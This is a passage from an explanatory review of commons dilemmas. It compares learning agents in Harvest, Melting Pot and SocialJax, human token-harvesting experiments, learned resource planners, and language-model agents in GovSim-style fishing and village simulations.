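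The isolated apple in Harvest shows how this could produce restraint. With five users and three dependent squares, leaving the apple gives the agent 0.70 less than eating it and gives the other four about 1.19 more between them. Treat those differences as the advantages of leaving it, and call the factor in front of the others' advantages w. The adjusted advantage is −0.70 + 1.19w, which is positive when w is above 0.59. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Duque and colleagues.)

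An agent that learns from the group's total reward in effect has w fixed at 1. It leaves the apple whatever the others have done, so it is easy to exploit. Under Advantage Alignment, w depends on how the agent has fared and becomes negative after enough bad experience.

In simpler games, the agents behaved as this reasoning predicts. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they learned something close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In a bargaining game, PPO agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other but never learned to retaliate against ordinary PPO agents, which exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other but did not let an agent that always defected exploit them.

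With seven players, however, the rule is less discriminating than tit-for-tat. The bracketed sum measures how well agent i has done, but not who was responsible. If one neighbour strips a patch, the same negative factor applies to the advantages of all six. The extra term then trains the agent to be less helpful to all of them, including those that held back.

### Scores on the open commons

Duque and colleagues tested their agents against Melting Pot 2.0's two pairs of strangers. On their scale, random agents score 0 and an exploiter should score 1:

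| Agents under test | With taggers | With pacifists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO, selfish | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO, summed rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Actor-critic, selfish | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Actor-critic, group-rewarded | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| OPRE, selfish | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| OPRE, group-rewarded | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Group reward slightly helped the actor-critic agents and badly hurt the other two kinds, so its effect on how agents do among strangers depends on the learning algorithm. Advantage Alignment did much better than everything else, whether or not the strangers used tagging.

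The margin is probably smaller than it looks. Duque and colleagues trained ten agents from different random seeds and reported the best, following the rules of a contest built on Melting Pot. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Agapiou and colleagues averaged their own baselines over three training runs, so a comparison with those averages favours the new method. The 1.63 is also not a contest score, because the contest used a different scale, on which 1 meant matching the best baseline, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of the entries.

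Agents can score highly without saving the commons. The map has six bushes, and in the recorded episodes the Advantage Alignment agents kept two alive for longer than the PPO agents did. Most of the stock still disappeared, although five agents may not be able to save all of it when two others keep overharvesting.

These agents are not independent learners either, because during training each one uses the others' rewards to learn to estimate how well they are doing. It doesn't need the strangers' rewards at test time. Duque and colleagues also prove that their extra term has no effect on agents that are already in a Nash equilibrium. If stripping the field is an equilibrium and a group has settled into it, the method doesn't push the group out. Any benefit has to come from steering agents toward a better outcome before they settle.

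### Which results come back in new implementations

The selfish agents in Melting Pot provide an independent check on the 2017 commons game because they use a new implementation and different algorithms. The collapse recurred, and all three selfish algorithms ended training on the open map with about 16 apples per agent, well below random play. Agapiou and colleagues still describe selfish actor-critic agents on that map as unsustainable.

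The recovery seen in 2017 did not recur. The agents could tag each other, as in 2017, and they trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes, whereas the 2017 agents had begun to recover after about 1,500 episodes. They also had memory, which the earlier agents lacked. Slower regrowth and a different field may explain the difference, because a patch thinned to one apple hardly regrows even if tagging removes some of the harvesters. The result is further evidence that the recovery depends on the details of the set-up.

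Excluding other agents has worked better than restraint. As in 2017, selfish agents that could defend a single entrance learned to defend it and to conserve the resource inside.

It is hard to know how much any of these scores would change with a new random seed. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm once per map, so the figures in the first table come from single runs. Settings also clearly matter. V-MPO came first and A3C last across all the games in 2021, but in 2022 an updated A3C, renamed the actor-critic baseline, came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component that rescales rewards during training, which V-MPO already had and A3C had lacked.

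Few outside groups could check this, because training on Melting Pot can require more than 1,000 processors and the code for its baseline agents isn't public. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine such games, including all three commons maps, to run on graphics chips. On a machine with one such chip, training is at least 50 times faster than with a standard set of Melting Pot baselines, so it is practical to repeat an experiment with many random seeds.

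They also count the apples left on the map, a direct measure of the stock that the 2017 metrics lacked.

SocialJax differs from the environments it copies in its layouts and in giving agents a grid of numbers instead of an image. In the main training curves for independent PPO, all the agents also share one neural network. Guo and colleagues offer separate networks as a slower option, and note that sharing pushes agents towards uniform conventions. Experiments on norms should use separate networks, because a group of identical agents can't show whether different individuals would come to agree on a rule.

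### What a test with strangers can show about a norm

Melting Pot comes close to the first section's test for a convention, which was to put trained agents among partners that ignore the pattern. But its score doesn't show whether the agents' restraint is a convention or a habit. When the group-rewarded agents' harvest fell, they may have kept sparing apples that the strangers then ate, or they may have started overharvesting too. Their low score with six strangers fits the first explanation, since selfish agents collected more in the same test, but the tagging could also explain it. An experimenter could find out by counting how often agents leave the last apple in a patch when they are next to it, with and without strangers nearby.

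It is also hard to tell from the scores whether agents are enforcing a norm. On the open map, the intended solution is to tag strangers that approach a patch, but an agent that tags everybody near an apple could score just as well. Adding a third kind of stranger, one that never tags and always spares the last apple, would help distinguish enforcement from indiscriminate tagging, because only a group with a norm should tag it less often than a pacifist that strips patches.

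These strangers have fixed policies, so even a group that tagged only overharvesters could not teach them, over many episodes, that stripping patches leads to punishment. A stranger might avoid an agent that has just tagged it, if it learned that response in training. Tagging therefore protects the apples in these tests mostly by removing the agents that would have eaten them, as it did in 2017.

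The turnover test from the first section would need unfamiliar agents that keep learning, so each group tested would require a new round of training. This was hardly practical when Melting Pot appeared, but it takes much less compute in SocialJax.

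## How do people behave in the same kind of commons?

The commons game follows the design of experiments in which groups of people harvest tokens on a computer screen, so we can compare learning agents with people in nearly the same situation. People start the experiment already able to talk and used to sharing with others, but they play only a few rounds, whereas the 2017 agents needed about 1,500 episodes before they began to recover from their collapse.

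### Five people and a screen of tokens

In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan, Ostrom and colleagues (2010) divided 165 people into 33 groups of five. Each group shared a 29-by-29 grid with 210 tokens. Players earned 2 cents for each token they collected, which they did by moving onto it and pressing the space bar. As in the commons game, tokens grew back faster where more were left. Each group played six four-minute periods.

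If everybody grabs tokens as fast as possible, the group collects a few more than the original 210 and has none left to collect for the rest of the period. With the best strategy, it can expect about 665. To do this, the players first wait for tokens to spread from 210 squares to about 420, which is half the grid. They then harvest only as fast as the tokens grow back, and take everything that is left just before time runs out.

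Each group had three periods in which its players could talk, fine one another or do both, and three in which they could do neither. About half the groups started with the periods without talk or fines. Players talked by text chat before a period started. Where fines were allowed, any player could pay 1 token during play to take 2 from another player.

Groups that started with neither option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and even faster in their second and third periods. Like the 2017 agents as they approached collapse, they had become better at harvesting but not at leaving tokens to regrow. According to the researchers' regression, these groups collected about 289, 279 and 269 tokens in the three periods, a little over 40% of what was possible.

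### What talk added

The regression separates the effect of what a group could do in the current period from the effect of what it had been able to do earlier:

| Condition | Change in tokens per group and period | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Talk now | +92 | 23 |
| Fines now | +4 | 22 |
| Extra effect of having both now | +13 | 27 |
| Talk in the first three periods | +121 | 17 |
| Fines in the first three periods | −32 | 16 |
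| Extra effect of having had both | −17 | 26 |

An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, and only the two effects of talk and the after-effect of fines are larger than that.

Talk also became more useful with practice. For groups that had started without it, the regression implies about 407 tokens in the first period with talk and 442, two-thirds of the maximum, in the third. The players mostly discussed when and where to harvest. One common plan was for nobody to harvest for a set time, which is how the best strategy begins.

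Groups that talked during the first three periods still harvested well after they lost the chat, with no significant drop, even though members could not renew the agreement, scold an offender or impose a fine. This suggests that the agreement can last, but the silent periods totaled only twelve minutes and the groups kept the same members.

Weaker influences on how much people harvest seem to fade sooner. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave players a default amount to extract from a common pool. A low default reduced extraction at first and a high one increased it, but both effects wore off, and the low default's effect wore off faster.

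In *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, Janssen explains that unenforceable promises work because most participants in these experiments are conditional cooperators, who hold back if they expect others to do so. Talking lets them show that they intend to hold back. For such people the commons is closer to an Assurance game than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the payments are the same.

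Talk may also help players understand the resource. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) found that most people struggled to learn sustainable use even with partners who were willing to cooperate, partly because they had trouble learning how the resource and the other players would respond. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues mention better understanding as one explanation for why talk helps, along with better coordination, peer pressure and a feeling of belonging to a group, but their experiment can't separate these explanations. To isolate understanding, researchers could show silent groups a plan that an earlier group had worked out. If the silent groups then did as well as groups that talked, they had mainly lacked a good plan.

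### Fines without words

Fines alone had no significant effect on how many tokens a group harvested. The plausible effects range from a loss of about 40 tokens to a gain of about 48, so fines may have helped modestly, but probably not as much as talk did. Groups that could fine each other in the first three periods harvested about 32 fewer tokens in each later period.

Groups that gained the power to fine after three periods without it also did significantly worse than before. The text of the 2010 paper describes this as a fall in gross earnings, but the chart it refers to shows earnings after subtracting the tokens lost to fines. Each fine took 1 token from the punisher and 2 from the target, so about three fines per period destroyed about 9 tokens.

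Janssen, Holahan and colleagues think that fines failed because players who were fined without an explanation could not tell what they had done wrong. They might have taken too many tokens, moved too fast, harvested in the wrong place or left tokens in the wrong pattern. The players' behaviour supports this. Fined players slowed down in groups that could talk, but behaved no differently from anyone else in groups that could not.

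Delay seems to have similarly confused the agents in Harvest, but the people in the laboratory could be fined immediately and still not know what the fine was for.

Players also gave different reasons for fining others when they could chat. Without chat, they said they had fined others for going too fast or having too many tokens, which is close to what the envious agent in Harvest punished. With chat, the main reason was that someone had broken the agreement. Players also scolded free riders in the chat.

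This is much better evidence of a norm than anything the independent learners produced in the commons game or Harvest. The group had a shared standard, and its members disapproved of those who broke it and sometimes punished them. Some of the evidence comes from a survey after the experiment, in which people may have given respectable reasons for fines they imposed out of irritation. But fined players slowed down only where groups could talk, and that finding doesn't rely on self-reports.

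Players issued no fines in half of the periods that allowed them. Many who could not talk to each other said they feared retaliation. Fined players retaliated only 13% of the time when players could not talk and 9% when they could, but the fear may still have deterred people from fining others.

Having fines as well as talk made restraint less durable. When groups lost both, their harvests fell significantly, unlike those of groups that had only talked. The fall occurred in groups that had actually used fines, and the researchers conclude that punishment erodes agreements. But weaker agreements could instead have led to more offences and therefore more fines. An experimenter could test this by having the computer impose a few fines in randomly chosen groups and checking whether their agreements lasted less well.

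### Two tokens or fifty

People in the 2010 experiment paid 1 token to fine another player 2 tokens, while an agent in Harvest loses 1 point of reward to take 50 from another agent. For a player in the experiment who cares only about tokens, taking one more is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of being fined by more than 50 percentage points. In Harvest, that threshold is 2 percentage points.

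People's fines were also rare. In periods when people could fine each other but not talk, a group imposed about one fine for every 90 tokens it collected, an average loss of about 0.02 tokens per token collected. If each fine had removed 50 tokens, the average loss would have been about 0.55. The laboratory fines were too small and infrequent for the lost tokens alone to deter a selfish player, so they could work only if the person fined understood and cared about what they meant.

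The size of the fine also affects who is willing to impose one. The envious agent in the earlier example was 4 apples behind one rival and level with the other three players, and it did slightly better by fining the rival 50. It would do worse at the prices people paid. Paying 1 to fine the rival 2 would cut the rival's lead by only 1 and put the agent 1 behind each of the other three, raising its total loss at that step from 5 to 8.5. People who paid such prices must have hoped to change someone's behaviour, or had motives that this simple version of envy leaves out.

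The differences in the sanctions make it easier to reconcile the results for people and agents:

| | People, 2010 | Commons game, 2017 | Harvest, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Sanction | Pay 1 to remove 2 | Time-out of 25 steps | Lose 1 to remove 50 |
| Without effective restraint or exclusion | Stock runs out | Stock runs out | Stock runs out |
| What improved the outcome | Talk | Tagging | Fines from an envious agent |

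People and agents both exhausted a commons that nobody governed, but agents recovered through force or very large fines, while people recovered by reaching an agreement. These results can't establish whether agents respond to punishment more than people do, because nobody tested people with fines of 50 or the envious agent with fines of 2. Both tests would be easy to run. Testing whether agents could recover by talking would be harder, because independent learners start without a language for proposing a plan or accusing someone of breaking it.

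People and learning agents behaved more alike in another kind of dilemma. *Modeling Human Reputation-seeking Behavior In A Spatio-temporally Complex Public Good Provision Game* compared anonymous groups with groups whose members could identify each other. Being identifiable made the same difference to people as to agents built to care about reputation, and both solved the problem by taking turns, although other solutions were available. Players had to supply a public good, not limit a harvest, so we can't infer from the results whether identifiable agents would leave more apples.

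### Fines that a group chooses

Players were more likely to understand fines in the earlier token game, which had a single pool and fixed payoffs, because the only thing they could do wrong was invest too many tokens. Ostrom and colleagues ran it in 1992 with communication, with fines, and with a choice of whether to have fines.

As the 2010 paper summarises those results, players who decided alone and anonymously invested far too much. Talking face to face greatly reduced this overinvestment, although each player's investment remained anonymous and nobody could enforce a promise. Fines also raised groups' earnings from the pool, but players lost more in fines and fees than they gained. Groups gained overall when they could talk, decide whether to adopt fines, and set the amounts themselves.

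Fines without talk improved gross earnings in the token game but not on the grid. This fits the idea that a fine works better when its meaning is obvious, but the two experiments also differed in timing. In earlier games with punishment, players made their decisions and could then punish in a separate stage. On the grid, players had to notice and respond to offences while harvesting against the clock.

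Janssen's review obscures this contrast. It cites the 2010 experiment and the earlier work as evidence that costly punishment lowers the harvesting rate, but the 2010 results support this only for groups that could also talk.

A group that agrees in advance on offences and fines still faces the second-order free-rider problem, because someone must pay the fee to impose each fine. But the punisher then acts on the group's behalf, so the target has less reason to treat the fine as an attack and retaliate. The selfish agents in Harvest had no way to punish on the group's behalf.

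### Paying for a fence

People can also divide a commons into territories, as the armed agent from 2017 did for itself. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, tested whether people would pay for such a division. Thirty-three groups of five undergraduates played, without talking, on a larger grid of 1,000 squares, half of them filled with tokens worth 1 cent each.

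The first round was open to everyone. Groups took 82 seconds on average to strip the grid, and each player collected about 180 tokens. Each could have collected about 540 by taking two tokens per second and leaving no large gaps. The researchers let the round continue after the tokens were gone so that players would experience what they had lost.

In 20 of the groups, each player then decided whether to pay 50 tokens for private property. If at least three of the five paid, each player got a fifth of the grid. If fewer paid, the grid stayed open and those who had paid lost their tokens. Forty-six of the 100 players paid, and nine groups got private property. Without holding a vote, the researchers imposed private property on another nine groups and left the grid open throughout for four others.

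Owners could still take tokens from their neighbours. The computer caught a thief 10% of the time and took away 5 tokens for the first detected offence, 10 for the second and 15 for each later one. On average, stealing a token therefore gained the thief half a token before they were first caught, nothing after they had been caught once, and lost them half a token after they had been caught twice.

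Property worked fairly well. Groups that had voted for it collected 278 tokens per person in the second round, compared with 178 in groups that had voted it down, and their tokens lasted more than three times as long. Owners stole only about 16 tokens each from their neighbours, mostly from just across the border, and 30% stole none. They stole more when the neighbour's plot was fuller than their own, but didn't single out people who had stolen from them.

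But owning a plot did not make people harvest it well. An owner who kept the plot half full could have collected about 660 tokens in that round, well over twice the average. A lone agent on a small map learned a near-optimal route because it had thousands of attempts, while these owners had only one.

Results did not differ significantly between groups that chose the property rule and groups that had it imposed by the experimenters. Imposed property yielded 289 tokens per person, with as much theft as chosen property. This is surprising, because Janssen's review describes field experiments in which people used a resource less well under imposed rules than under rules they had agreed on, though it also mentions an opposite result from an authoritarian society. In the 2008 experiment, players bought the rule without discussing it, and most buyers said they wanted control of their own plot or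 better results for themselves. Only 20% mentioned a benefit for the whole group, so the vote probably did little to create a shared standard.

In the third round, the researchers removed the property boundaries. In groups that had chosen property, the total harvest fell from 1,390 tokens to 1,002, still somewhat above the 892 of the first round. In groups with imposed property, it fell from 1,447 to 935, not significantly above the first round's 864. (The text presents 1,390 and 1,447 as third-round results, but they match the second-round averages multiplied by five.) Groups that had never had property did not improve, so two rounds of depleting the tokens did not teach people to hold back.

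The improvement came mainly from the players who had paid for the rule. They kept harvesting slowly, and the players who had voted against the rule took advantage of them. Harvests became more unequal than in the first round. By the test for a convention, the payers were following a habit they had learned on their own plots, because they kept to it while others in the group ignored it. They could not punish those others or even complain to them.

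### A planner that divides the pool

When users can neither talk to nor punish one another, someone outside the group can still decide who gets what. Janssen's review reports that centralised sanctions work better and last longer than punishment between individuals. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained a neural network to manage a pool for human players.

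Four players share a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, a planner allocates some or all of it, and each player decides how much of their allocation to return and keeps the rest as earnings. The returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool. If the planner divides all 200 units equally, each player gets 50. By returning about 36 each, the players can refill the pool and keep about 14 each per round.

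The researchers compared the planner with three fixed rules. The equal rule gives everyone the same share, regardless of how much they returned. Under this rule, a player who returns 1 unit adds 1.4 units to the pool but gets back only 0.35 units, so a player who keeps everything ends up with more in the short run.

The proportional rule divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round, so someone who returned half the total gets half the pool. As long as the pool is below its limit, a player gets back 1.4 for each unit returned, as if everyone had a private account. This gives players a strong reason to return something, but a player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, and then has nothing to return. The mixed rule averages the other two.

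Reinforcement learning needs far more games than people can reasonably play, so Koster and colleagues first trained networks to imitate human players. They then trained the planner on these virtual players, with the players' total earnings as its reward. Finally, they tested it on new people. In the first experiment, 40 groups played up to 40 rounds under each rule:

| Allocation | Games lasting 40 rounds | With all four players still in | Gini coefficient of earnings |
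|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 35% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The last figure in the third column is uncertain because the paper says that 55% "of these" games kept all four players. "These" could mean the 65% of games that lasted, which gives about 14 games, or all 40 games, which gives exactly 22. The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules is not much of a success, since most of those groups soon had very little to share.

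Players earned about 150% more under the learned planner than under the proportional rule, but the pool did not last significantly longer. The proportional rule sustained the pool in almost as many games, though often only one player was still using it by the end. The planner's main advantage was that more people kept using the pool, which the stock level alone would not have shown.

### How the planner treats free riders

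Koster and colleagues found that the planner shared more equally when the pool was full and was harsher when it was low. It often gave players who returned nothing no allocation for one to five rounds, then readmitted them with a generous offer. The proportional rule never readmits players in this way, and the researchers compare that rule to a grim trigger, which Ostrom's group never found in the field. The planner learned a policy closer to that of the long-lived communities, although it was given no information about them.

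The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the planner. It gives the equal share a weight of

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

and the proportional share the remaining weight, where R is the size of the pool. At 150 units, the equal part is only 0.2% of the allocation. It rises to about 10% at 180 units, 32% at 190 and 100% at 200. An excluded player therefore has to wait until the pool is almost full. Readmitting players earlier would not help much, because a tiny allocation leaves them with too little to return. Players could return only whole units, so someone who received less than 1 unit had to keep it.

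With new groups of people, the simple rule produced about as much as the planner and shared it more equally. Koster and colleagues then trained a second planner on more human data. Players earned somewhat more under it than under the simple rule, but the earnings were again less equal. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they rated as fairer and easier to understand.

That preference doesn't show how people would judge the two policies if they understood both equally well. The researchers explained the simple rule to the people who played under it, but told those who played under the planner only that it was trying to make everyone as much money as possible. Still, a rule that takes three sentences to explain has a practical advantage over a neural network that its designers have to interpret.

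In another experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row under either the second planner or the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, so the planner's benefit was not only due to players' inexperience. The evidence for longer games comes from simulations, in which virtual players lasted an average of 271 rounds with the original planner and 105 under the proportional rule, though results varied widely between games.

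Koster and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments differ from the classic problem because players can't take whatever they like from the pool. In effect, the planner sets a quota for each person. It also does all the monitoring and punishing, so players don't need to care whether anyone else is cheating. They may return enough to keep the pool going because they have learned what the planner rewards. To test whether groups have also formed a convention or norm of their own, an experimenter could replace the planner with the equal rule after 20 rounds. Groups that have formed one should sustain the pool for longer than groups that played under the equal rule from the start.

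### Many pools and simulated players

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* extends the idea of a learned planner to 50 players on a network. Cooperators contribute to their own local pool and their neighbours' pools, and the planner divides each pool among the players connected to it.

All the players are simulated, and they change their behaviour by imitation. At each step, a player compares its latest payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour. If the neighbour earned 1 unit more, the player copies the neighbour's choice with 73% probability. Players with too few resources can't cooperate, even if they would otherwise copy a neighbour who does.

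Equal and proportional sharing fail in much the same way as they did with people. Equal sharing drives cooperation to almost zero. Proportional sharing keeps about half the players cooperating but leaves a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, because defectors run out of resources and can't start contributing again. On networks with a few highly connected players, the learned planner raises cooperation to nearly 100% within 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

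The planner needed a lot of guidance to achieve high cooperation. In eight training runs without guidance, cooperation averaged 5%. When the planner could imitate the equal and proportional rules early in training, the average was 61%, and no run exceeded 90%. When it could also imitate a rule based on the one Koster and colleagues wrote by hand, seven of the eight runs exceeded 90%. The network planner's success is therefore only weak evidence that learning would discover good allocation rules from scratch.

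The planner was also less reliable in longer tests on networks not used in training. On two of the four types of network, cooperation rose and then declined. A simpler rule that the researchers derived from the planner remained stable on all four. This rule lets poorly connected players keep more of their own pool at some resource levels, rewards moderately connected players mainly for contributing, and shares more equally around highly connected players when resources are plentiful.

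It is not yet known whether people would cooperate under this rule. Koster and colleagues fitted their virtual players to human behaviour and tested the predictions with new groups, but the simulated players on the network only copy neighbours who seem to be doing better. They can't resent an allocation, misunderstand it or agree to ignore it.

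## Do language-model agents develop sustainable norms?

Agents built on large language models can propose a plan, promise to keep to it and accuse someone of breaking it, which the independent learners in the commons game could not do. A language model is a neural network trained to continue human text and then, usually, to follow instructions. A program turns the model into an agent by sending it a description of its situation and a record of earlier events, then carrying out the action it writes in reply.

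Language-model agents start with a great deal of knowledge. Their training text very likely covered overfishing, Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages, whereas the 2017 agents had to learn from their own rewards that an empty patch never regrows. In most experiments the language model's network also stays fixed, so the agent adapts only through the record of past rounds and conversations it is given. If a group of such agents conserves its fish, they may have worked out a rule together, or each may be following its training text's account of how people should behave in such situations.

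### A month in GovSim

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that later researchers have often adapted. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation carries out all the decisions at once and makes them public, and the agents then talk freely. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tons, and the agents' instructions explain this growth. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

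When the lake is full, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100. If they each take 12, the remaining 40 tons double to 80. Taking 12 each again leaves 20 tons, which double to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake.

Suppose instead that four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11. The next month starts with 98 tons, so the group has to catch 2 tons less than usual to refill the lake. If all five share that cut equally, the fifth agent gains 1 ton and loses 0.4. A fisher alone on the lake would lose the full 2 tons, so it would have no reason to overfish.

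Piatti and colleagues told the agents one of three stories with the same arithmetic, about fish in a lake, sheep on a pasture or factories polluting a river. They ran each model five times with each story:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 15 | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62 |
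| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

Each agent harvests 120 units if the group takes only its sustainable share all year. Most of the weaker models took everything in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units.

Greed was probably not the main reason the agents overharvested. In a separate test, Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a harvest without group discussion, and even the best models chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. How often a model did so accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Many of the agents apparently failed to see what their harvest would do to the stock, so its collapse is weak evidence that they were unwilling to hold back. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

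### Talk, and a hint that contains the answer

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions between agents for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Without them, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. In most of the conversations that the researchers analysed, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable amount.

Talking therefore seems to help these agents, as it helped people harvesting tokens. But *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to study coordination without talk, describes the discussion period as also when agents learn what everyone harvested. If Piatti and colleagues' agents lost that information too, some of the extra overuse could have occurred because they couldn't monitor one another. *Theory of Scene* removes the discussion but still shows agents all earlier harvests, so running the 2024 models in that version would separate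 the effect of negotiation from that of monitoring.

The people in the token experiment also scolded and fined those who broke an agreement. GovSim's agents made agreements too, but had no fines to back them up. When Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' remarks into categories, most were negotiation, and punishment and excuses together made up only 1%. Some of the negotiation may have been disapproval, because the researchers counted disagreement as negotiation. They also mention that other agents showed concern when someone took far too much, and that offenders tended to avoid the subject.

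Piatti and colleagues also tried a form of moral reasoning called universalisation, in which a person judges an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this addition, groups survived four months longer on average and harvested 29 more units per agent.

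However, the universalisation hint includes the sustainable amount, so an agent could do better just by treating that number as a limit. *Theory of Scene* leaves the hint out because it would give agents the reasoning that a coordination method should produce. A fairer test of universalisation would be to ask agents what would happen if everyone did the same, and let them work out the sustainable amount themselves.

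### Villagers who vote on a rule

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues made the consequences of fishing harder to calculate. Their villagers share a lake that can hold 300 fish, but they have to infer how fast the fish breed and how many they will catch for a given effort from their own and others' results.

In each round, a villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish. It then eats a fixed amount, and it dies if its savings fall below zero. It can also punish another villager by reducing that villager's savings. At the end of the round, every villager revises its personal strategy and proposes a policy for the community. The villagers then vote, and the winning policy goes into everyone's instructions for the next round.

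If x fish remain after the harvest, the lake gains

$$r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{300}\right)$$

new fish. The growth rate r is 0.2 in the "harsh" setting and 0.6 in the "rich" one. Growth is fastest at 150 fish, when the lake gains 15 fish per round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one.

The researchers first ran the game with simple rule-based villagers that copied the strategies of more successful ones. The language-model villagers see everyone's effort and total payoff, but don't automatically imitate whoever is doing well.

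Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Each villager started with an altruistic belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others did. The researchers ran selfish, altruistic and mixed groups ten times in each setting, for up to 50 rounds.

In the harsh setting, the larger models lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while the smaller ones collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, significantly longer than any other model, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time in the rich setting, and the mix of starting beliefs for only 2%.

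A run in this game also ends as soon as one villager starves, so a group can "collapse" while the lake is full of fish. A short survival time therefore doesn't always indicate overfishing. Gupta and colleagues found that altruistic groups of smaller models sometimes starved because they fished too little, and that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on cautious harvests. Those two models may also have failed because they fished too little.

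### What the vote contributed

To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed the voting, the information about other villagers' success, or both, for three of the models:

| What the villagers had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about others' success | 17.6 |
| Voting | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

(The last figure is an inference. Gupta and colleagues compare each version with an average of 20.98, and the size of their statistical tests implies that this average covers all four versions.)

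Voting on a shared rule clearly helped more than seeing who was doing well, probably because the most successful villager in an early round is often the one that overfished, so its neighbours learn to overfish too. Selfish groups with voting alone lasted 38 rounds on average. Voting didn't help every model, though. GPT-4o averaged only about 17 rounds with voting alone, compared with 32 for the other two.

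The winning policies became more specific over time. One DeepSeek-R1 group first recommended maximum effort, then cut this to 0.6 by round 10. By round 50, its policy was to "enforce strict effort range of 0.6-0.65 with penalties" and to support the villagers most at risk of starving. A GPT-4o group lowered its target from 1.0 to 0.6 over the first 30 rounds in an example given by Gupta and colleagues, although Gupta and colleagues write that GPT-4o hardly changed its targets.

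This looks more like norm-making than anything agents did in the commons game. The agents stated a standard, adopted it together, revised it and mentioned penalties. But the designers set up the vote, repeated the winning rule to every villager and told villagers to consider punishing violators. The agents had to come up with the rule and be willing to follow it.

It is less clear whether the language-model villagers enforced the rule. Gupta and colleagues report how long groups lasted and how much they harvested, but not who punished whom. Among the rule-based villagers, cooperation faded faster once punishment stopped, but a language model might keep to a rule because its instructions repeat it. Gupta and colleagues also describe punishment as costly, but their parameter table gives the punisher's cost as 0. If the language-model runs used that value, the villagers never faced the second-order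 free-rider problem. Switching off punishment halfway through a run while still displaying the rule would show how much the villagers' restraint depended on enforcement.

Agents may also fail to adopt good rules that are available to them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of GovSim write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine excessive catches, move fish between agents or expel someone, and it stays in force once enacted. In the hardest setting, where the lake can't feed all five, the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group but voted them down.

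Some of the laws would have removed members, so that result does not simply show a failure to cooperate. A group may have good reasons to reject a law that sacrifices a member, and the agents voiced ethical concerns throughout. Comparing votes on expulsion with votes on catch limits would show whether they objected to sacrificing members or to limiting their catch. The simulation also enforces any law that passes, so the agents, like those that signed binding contracts, could choose a rule without having to enforce it themselves.

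### Whether better reasoning brings more restraint

The 2024 results suggested that smarter agents would conserve more, since the models that best understood the lake also sustained it longest. Some later evidence supports this. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, lasted longest in the rich village. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended reasoning also partly corrected the self-defeating votes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes work by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences used a common pool more sustainably than short-sighted ones.

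*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found the opposite in public goods games, where players contribute to a shared fund and can punish one another. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reasoning models avoided paying to punish others and free-rode more often than other models, so they and their groups earned less.

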